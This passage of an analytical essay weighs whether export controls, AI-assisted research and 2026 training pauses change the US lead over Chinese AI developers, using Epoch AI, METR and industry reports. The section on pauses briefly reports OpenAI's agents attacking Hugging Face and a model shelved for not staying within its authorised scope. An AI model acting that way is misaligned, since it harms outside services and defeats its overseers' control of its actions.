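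Huawei can't make up for weaker chips by producing more of them. Epoch AI expects it to make 1.5 million in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 5.9 million. Huawei's chips would provide computing power equal to 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. High-bandwidth memory is the main bottleneck. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million units of foreign memory before the US restricted it in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. About a third of Huawei's 2026 chips depend on stockpiled or smuggled memory. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output would be about 1% of Nvidia's in 2028. Ten times as much memory from smugglers would raise that to only 11%.

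Training on Ascend chips has also been difficult. In 2025 Huawei sent engineers to DeepSeek's offices to help train its planned R2 model, but they couldn't complete a successful run, according to a Financial Times report relayed in eWeek's *DeepSeek’s AI Model Launch Delayed Due to Chip Struggles*. DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips for training and kept Huawei's for answering users' queries. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* attributes such difficulties to buggy, poorly documented software. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for at least a few more years, but thinks they can train on Chinese ones at a higher cost.

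GLM-5.2 would be an important exception if Z.ai trained it entirely on Ascend chips, as claimed, but this remains unconfirmed. Verifying the claim would require knowing which chips Z.ai used at every stage, including pre-training the base model and running failed experiments. Three months after GLM-5.2's release, Epoch AI wrote that Chinese laboratories still use Nvidia chips when they can. Reuters' report also casts doubt on the claim. If Z.ai could already train its best models on Ascend chips alone, losing rented Nvidia chips should not threaten GLM-5.5 much, unless Z.ai can't get enough Ascend chips.

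The delivery company Meituan makes a similar claim, that it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether this is plausible. The chips would provide ample raw computing power. Even at half the speed of an H100, 50,000 of them could do as much computation as DeepSeek-V3's final training run in under five days. But it is unclear whether so many chips can work together for weeks without constant failures.

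### Did the controls work late, or backfire?

When the controls began in October 2022, some experts put the US lead at three years or more (Chow 2026, *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*). The lead shrank to months while the controls were in force, which makes them look like a clear failure.

The controls may not have taken full effect yet. Chinese developers still had H800s and H20s they had bought legally, along with smuggled and rented chips, and Huawei still had foreign memory. In 2026 several of these sources began to shrink at the same time. If Huawei's 880,000 H100-equivalents were China's only new supply that year, the country's stock would grow by a little under 50%, while Nvidia's output alone would more than double the world's stock. China's share would then fall from about 9% to 6%, although smuggling, licensed imports and other Chinese chipmakers should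 make the drop smaller. Epoch AI tentatively attributes the steady lag of past years to a gap in computing power that hadn't changed much, but that gap may no longer be stable.

The opposing explanation is that scarcity made Chinese developers stronger. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* connects the shortage to more efficient open-weight models and notes that Chinese chips already run popular models and are starting to train new ones. Scarcity probably did encourage efficiency, but US companies can use any efficient method that Chinese developers publish. Nobody knows how much faster DeepSeek or Moonshot would have advanced with more chips. Moonshot still looks abroad for Nvidia chips when it could buy or rent Chinese ones, which suggests that Chinese developers think the shortage hurts them.

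The two explanations lead to different predictions for 2027. If the controls are having a delayed effect, GLM-5.5 and Kimi K4 should arrive months behind schedule, and Chinese developers should take longer than the usual four to nine months to match new US models. The catch-up formula used earlier for algorithmic efficiency gives a rough estimate of the effect. A follower with a tenth of the leader's computing power and efficiency gains of 6x a year needs about nine months to match the leader's model if its computing power grows 4.1x a year, but nearly 13 months if it grows only 1.5x. A developer could temporarily avoid some of this delay by moving chips from experiments or customer service to its final training run.

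If scarcity has instead made Chinese developers self-sufficient, Moonshot should continue to put out a major release roughly every six months, and at least one leading model should come with a detailed account of its training on Chinese chips. An on-time Kimi K4 wouldn't be enough evidence by itself, because Moonshot might have found a way around the rental rule.

Comparing Chinese companies with one another would help separate the effect of the rental rule from the effect of the US defences against distillation. The defences affect all of them, while the rule should hurt Moonshot more than developers that own their chips or rent them in China. If Moonshot falls behind its Chinese rivals in 2027, the shortage of chips is a more likely cause than the defences.

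### The nine-month forecast

Tom's Hardware forecast in November that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, but it did not estimate how many chips China will lose or how that would affect its models. The headline blames export controls and immature Chinese chips as well as distillation defences. In the article itself, though, a lag of three to six months grows to nine "if distillation curbs the development of Chinese AI models even further". The nine-month figure evidently comes from DeepSeek employees' guess about the effect of a complete block on distillation.

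The starting point is also doubtful, because it comes from Mozilla's comparison of open-weight and closed models. Chinese developers have recently taken about nine months to pass US models on the ECI, so by that measure a nine-month lag would be no change.

Moonshot's internal estimate is a better basis for a forecast about chips, although it comes from one anonymous person. Suppose each Moonshot model is five months behind on its release day, as Kimi K3 was, and falls another month behind every month until the next release. The lag would average eight months and peak at 11 if releases were six months apart, or average 11 months and peak at 17 if they were 12 months apart. This is close to a worst case for China as a whole, because it assumes that Moonshot loses all its overseas capacity and that no other Chinese developer releases a better model in the meantime.

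## Whether AI-assisted research turns a lead into a larger one

A developer with few chips can't run many AI research agents. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reported that in August 2026, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Such agents can widen a lead only if they speed up the leader's research more than the follower's AI speeds up the follower's research. Even then, the lead won't grow if slower steps, such as large experiments, cancel out the time saved, or if the follower can quickly copy the results.

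### When the loop sustains itself

AI that helps build better AI creates a feedback loop, but each further improvement is harder to find. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, ask which effect is stronger once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. The answer depends on r, the number of times software doubles in efficiency when the total research effort to date doubles. If S is the efficiency of the software and I is the total effort so far, then in suitable units

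S = I^r and dI/dt = S

The second equation holds because more efficient software lets the same chips run more researchers, or better ones. Each doubling of S then takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. Suppose the first doubling takes six months. If r is 1.5, the next two take 4.8 and 3.8 months, and progress keeps accelerating without any new chips. If r is 0.7, they take 8.1 and 10.9 months, and progress slows.

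Eth and Davidson think the historical evidence suggests that r could be high enough for progress to accelerate. But in the past, developers got more chips for experiments as they hired more researchers, so it is hard to tell how much the researchers contributed. Researchers who think faster also still have to wait for experiments. If experiments take up half of a project's time, researchers who think ten times as fast finish the project only 1.8 times as fast, and thinking even faster could never more than double the pace. Training a new model from scratch also takes months. Eth and Davidson see possible ways around both obstacles, such as testing ideas on small models, although some of the most important past methods showed their full value only at large scale.

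Even a self-sustaining loop lengthens the lag in months only if the follower's loop runs more slowly, for instance because the follower has fewer chips. If the follower has the same r and the same number of chips, it goes through the same acceleration a few months later.

So far, AI does only part of the research, which weakens the feedback loop. Cunningham and colleagues judged in September 2026 that the feedback was "not currently strong enough" to sustain itself. In the same month, Ramez Naam argued that it would need to be five to ten times stronger to do so. A weaker loop still speeds up progress. If each unit of progress leads to x further units, the total is 1/(1 − x) units, and the loop sustains itself once x reaches 1. On this simple reading, Naam's estimate implies that x is between 0.1 and 0.2, so AI would be making progress 11% to 25% faster.

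### What it means for Claude to lead

Anthropic says Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development as of August, up from under 1% in February 2026. The ratings use a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL4, the "leads" level, the AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises, so Claude doesn't decide what to research in that 26% of the work. Anthropic found no area in which Claude had reached AL5. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, according to Mint. At AL3, the AI collaborates, doing large parts of a task under close direction. Anthropic's own models made the ratings from internal records such as Slack messages.

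The share of work that involves Claude doesn't tell us how much faster research gets done. Suppose the percentages are shares of working time, and Claude makes the work it leads ten times as fast. If it saved no time elsewhere, research as a whole would be only 1.3 times as fast. If it also doubled the speed of the 64% of work on which it collaborates, research would be 2.2 times as fast. The less publicised 64% therefore matters more for overall speed, but the index doesn't measure how much time Claude saves there.

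People have become the bottleneck in some of this work. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that reviewing Claude's code became a constraint once Claude wrote so much of it. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports Anthropic's finding that agents spend about 80% of their session time waiting for human input. Setting up and supervising AI accounted for 22% of interactive sessions in spring 2026, up from 10% the previous autumn.

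Employees' own estimates of their productivity are much higher than outside ones. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputed that Mythos had quadrupled their productivity. Redwood's best guess was that AI helped about as much as making employees work 1.55 times as fast, and it thought well-informed Anthropic employees would agree more with 1.5 than with four. By October, users of Anthropic's most capable internal model were reporting that they were 12 times as productive as without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. These estimates may include work that people would never have done without AI, and a 12-fold gain on individual tasks doesn't mean the next model will be developed 12 times as fast.

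OpenAI announced on 6 September that it had an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the direction, and more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully needed human intervention. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

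Both companies chose what to measure and publish. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the existing evidence insufficient and notes that it depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases from companies. Benchmarks don't fill the gap because, as *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) points out, they may not reflect how much of the real work AI does. The paper suggests also tracking measures such as the share of research spending that goes to capital instead of staff.

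### METR's estimate for Anthropic

The best outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, held about 15 interviews and studied internal data. They took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

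METR's main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the ECI. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

Research may not have sped up sharply between September and November, even though Anthropic's September system card found no sustained twofold acceleration. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi reports that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, and that a later card for a Haiku model estimated about 1.7. Adding recent unreleased models raised the estimate to 1.9. All of these figures lie within METR's interval.

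METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, and is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. That rules out an explanation Todd suggested in the spring. The essay *over eight months of progress in two analyzing the mythos* had argued that Claude Mythos Preview represented at least half a year of normal progress in two months. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd replied to such claims that an unusually large and unsustainable increase in training compute might explain one strong result. He also doubted that AI had made researchers productive enough for a large acceleration. By November, thezvi reports, Todd was extrapolating Anthropic's figures to nearly full automation by the end of 2027.

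However, ruling out training compute doesn't prove that AI caused the rest. METR thinks that other causes played a large role in late 2025. Its estimate also covers only tasks that a program or a language model can grade. Chan and Huamani note in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that messier work may have improved more slowly.

The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR says the difference may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its later progress look faster, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

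Anthropic may also simply have been catching up. In Epoch AI's table, Anthropic's best model in early October 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 3.4 points below OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro. By June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had the highest score. Anthropic's public models gained about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus to Sonnet 4.5, then 22 points a year up to Fable 5. To overtake a rival, a company has to improve faster than the frontier for a while, so Anthropic's doubling doesn't mean that the frontier is moving twice as fast.

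Outsiders can't check much of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR saw no bottleneck likely to stop further progress within 12 months, whether in computing power for experiments, data or new ideas. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more, and Anthropic also redacted METR's analysis of them. Even if METR is right, a company with far fewer chips than Anthropic could still run short of computing power for experiments.

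### The frontier on the public index

If AI-assisted research had doubled the speed of the whole frontier, the ECI should show it. Epoch AI's straight line through the record-setting reasoning models, extended to 3 September 2026, gives a score of 165.3, with a 90% prediction interval from 162.0 to 170.8. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began rolling out that day, scored 167, about six weeks ahead of the trend and well within the interval.

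The rate of progress depends on the starting model. The frontier rose by about 16 points a year from GPT-5 to Astra, and by about 18 from GPT-5 Pro, which was released two months after GPT-5. The second rate is about a quarter higher than the 15 points a year over METR's baseline period, but it is inflated because GPT-5 Pro was two points below the trend line.

The index is precise enough to rule out a doubling that began in October 2025. At the doubled rate of 28 points a year, the frontier would have risen from GPT-5 Pro's 150 to about 176 by Astra's release. But the index could easily have missed a doubling that began in June 2026, close to when Amodei thinks progress sped up. That would have added only about three points by September, and would not have pushed the frontier out of the prediction interval until mid-November. A score above 175 in early December would be the first clear sign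 of it.

Anthropic's internal progress may also be ahead of the public frontier. The Indian Express reported that METR's estimate relies partly on three unreleased models that Anthropic finished training between July and October.

The US lead over China didn't grow steadily either while AI took on more of Anthropic's research. The best US model was 5.0 points ahead when DeepSeek released V3.2-Exp in September 2025, and 5.2 points ahead when Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. By 3 September Astra was almost 10 points ahead of K3, but the US lead was already that large in March, before Moonshot and Z.ai released better models.

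### How much of the same help followers have

Developers that are behind can also use AI to do research. Kimi K3 was about five months behind on the ECI, so a Chinese developer that relied on it in July had roughly the help that Anthropic had in February, when Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's research. If models become much more useful for research at around that level of capability, a five-month lag could make a large difference for a while.

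A follower can also use US models, and a good coding agent is useful even if its reasoning is hidden. But Chinese developers can't rent the models that Anthropic uses only internally, and Anthropic employees report a much larger benefit from those than from Mythos 5. Chinese developers also need chips, or money to rent them, to run thousands of agents.

METR's figures give a rough estimate of *a*, the extra yearly progress that the leader gets from each point of lead in the earlier gap model. Suppose the frontier used to rise by 14 points a year, 80% of the acceleration comes from AI, and this contribution grew evenly from zero over the year to October 2026. A follower whose research models are five months older gets seven twelfths of that contribution. Dividing the follower's yearly shortfall by a lead of 9 points gives *a*. The last two columns use the earlier values of g = 15, f = 6 and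 s = 1, which give a gap of 9 points and a lag of seven months without compounding.

| Acceleration of the frontier | AI's contribution, points a year | Follower's shortfall, points a year | a | Gap settles at | Lag settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4x (all developers) | 4.5 | 1.9 | 0.2 | 11 points | 8 months |
| 2x (Anthropic only) | 11.2 | 4.7 | 0.5 | 18 points | 9 months |

Even if Anthropic's doubling applied to the whole frontier, the lag would grow by only about two months, and that would take years. The gap would grow without limit only if *a* reached *s*, which is twice the higher estimate. A follower that uses the newest public US models would lose less than the table suggests, and one without enough chips to run many agents would lose more. But *a* could rise quickly. The share of work led by Claude rose from almost nothing to a quarter in six months, and if AI's contribution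 to research keeps growing at a similar pace, these estimates will soon be too low.

Copying would reduce the advantage. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions partly because publishing the details "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster". He also called the details commercially sensitive. Anthropic evidently thinks rivals could use what it has learned, so some of its gain may last only while the details stay secret. METR studied only Anthropic, so there is no comparable estimate for Moonshot or DeepSeek.

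### What a pause costs the leader

US companies also slowed themselves down several times in 2026, and a government order interrupted access to two of Anthropic's models.

| Interruption in 2026 | Length | What stopped |
|---|---|---|
| US order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | 18 days | Customers' access |
| OpenAI's pause, August | 2 weeks | Reinforcement learning meant to prepare its latest models for release |
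| Anthropic's pause, summer | Several weeks | Higher-risk reinforcement learning environments |
| OpenAI's second pause, September | No end date announced | Other training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | 2.5 to 7 weeks until GPT-6.2 | Public release |
| Anthropic's delay, November | At least 6 weeks | Training of its next model |

OpenAI's August pause followed its agents' attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI also held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, and it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. The September pause may have disrupted research the most. Agents need tools to write code and run experiments, so a ban on tool use with the most capable models could halt much of the AI-assisted research.

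If a leader stops improving completely while the follower continues, the lead shrinks by a week for each week of the pause. A six-week pause would remove 15% to 20% of a lead of seven to nine months. Most of the interruptions in the table shortened the lead by less than their full length, because they stopped only part of the work. Withdrawing Fable 5 cost Anthropic revenue, but its researchers kept what they had learned, and distillers briefly lost access to the model. The lengths also can't be added together to get a national total, because Anthropic or Google can still advance the US frontier while OpenAI pauses.

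A pause takes months to shorten the backward-looking lag. Suppose the US frontier stops advancing for six weeks from the start of December, with Chinese developers seven months behind. Through the winter and spring, they match models that US companies released before the pause, so the measured lag stays at seven months. It drops to five and a half months only in July, when they pass the level at which the US stopped. The score gap, by contrast, narrows by about 1.6 points during the pause. Stable lags in late 2026 therefore can't show that the summer's pauses didn't reduce the US lead.

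After a pause, the leader can regain some of the lead it lost, because a follower that has come closer has less to copy. In the gap model without compounding, half of the loss disappears within about eight months. With *a* at 0.5, this takes nearly 17 months, because the leader has also lost some of the advantage that made it faster. If *a* exceeded *s*, the loss would keep growing after the pause ended. A short pause therefore harms a leader least when its AI doesn't yet speed up its research much more than its rivals' AI speeds up theirs.
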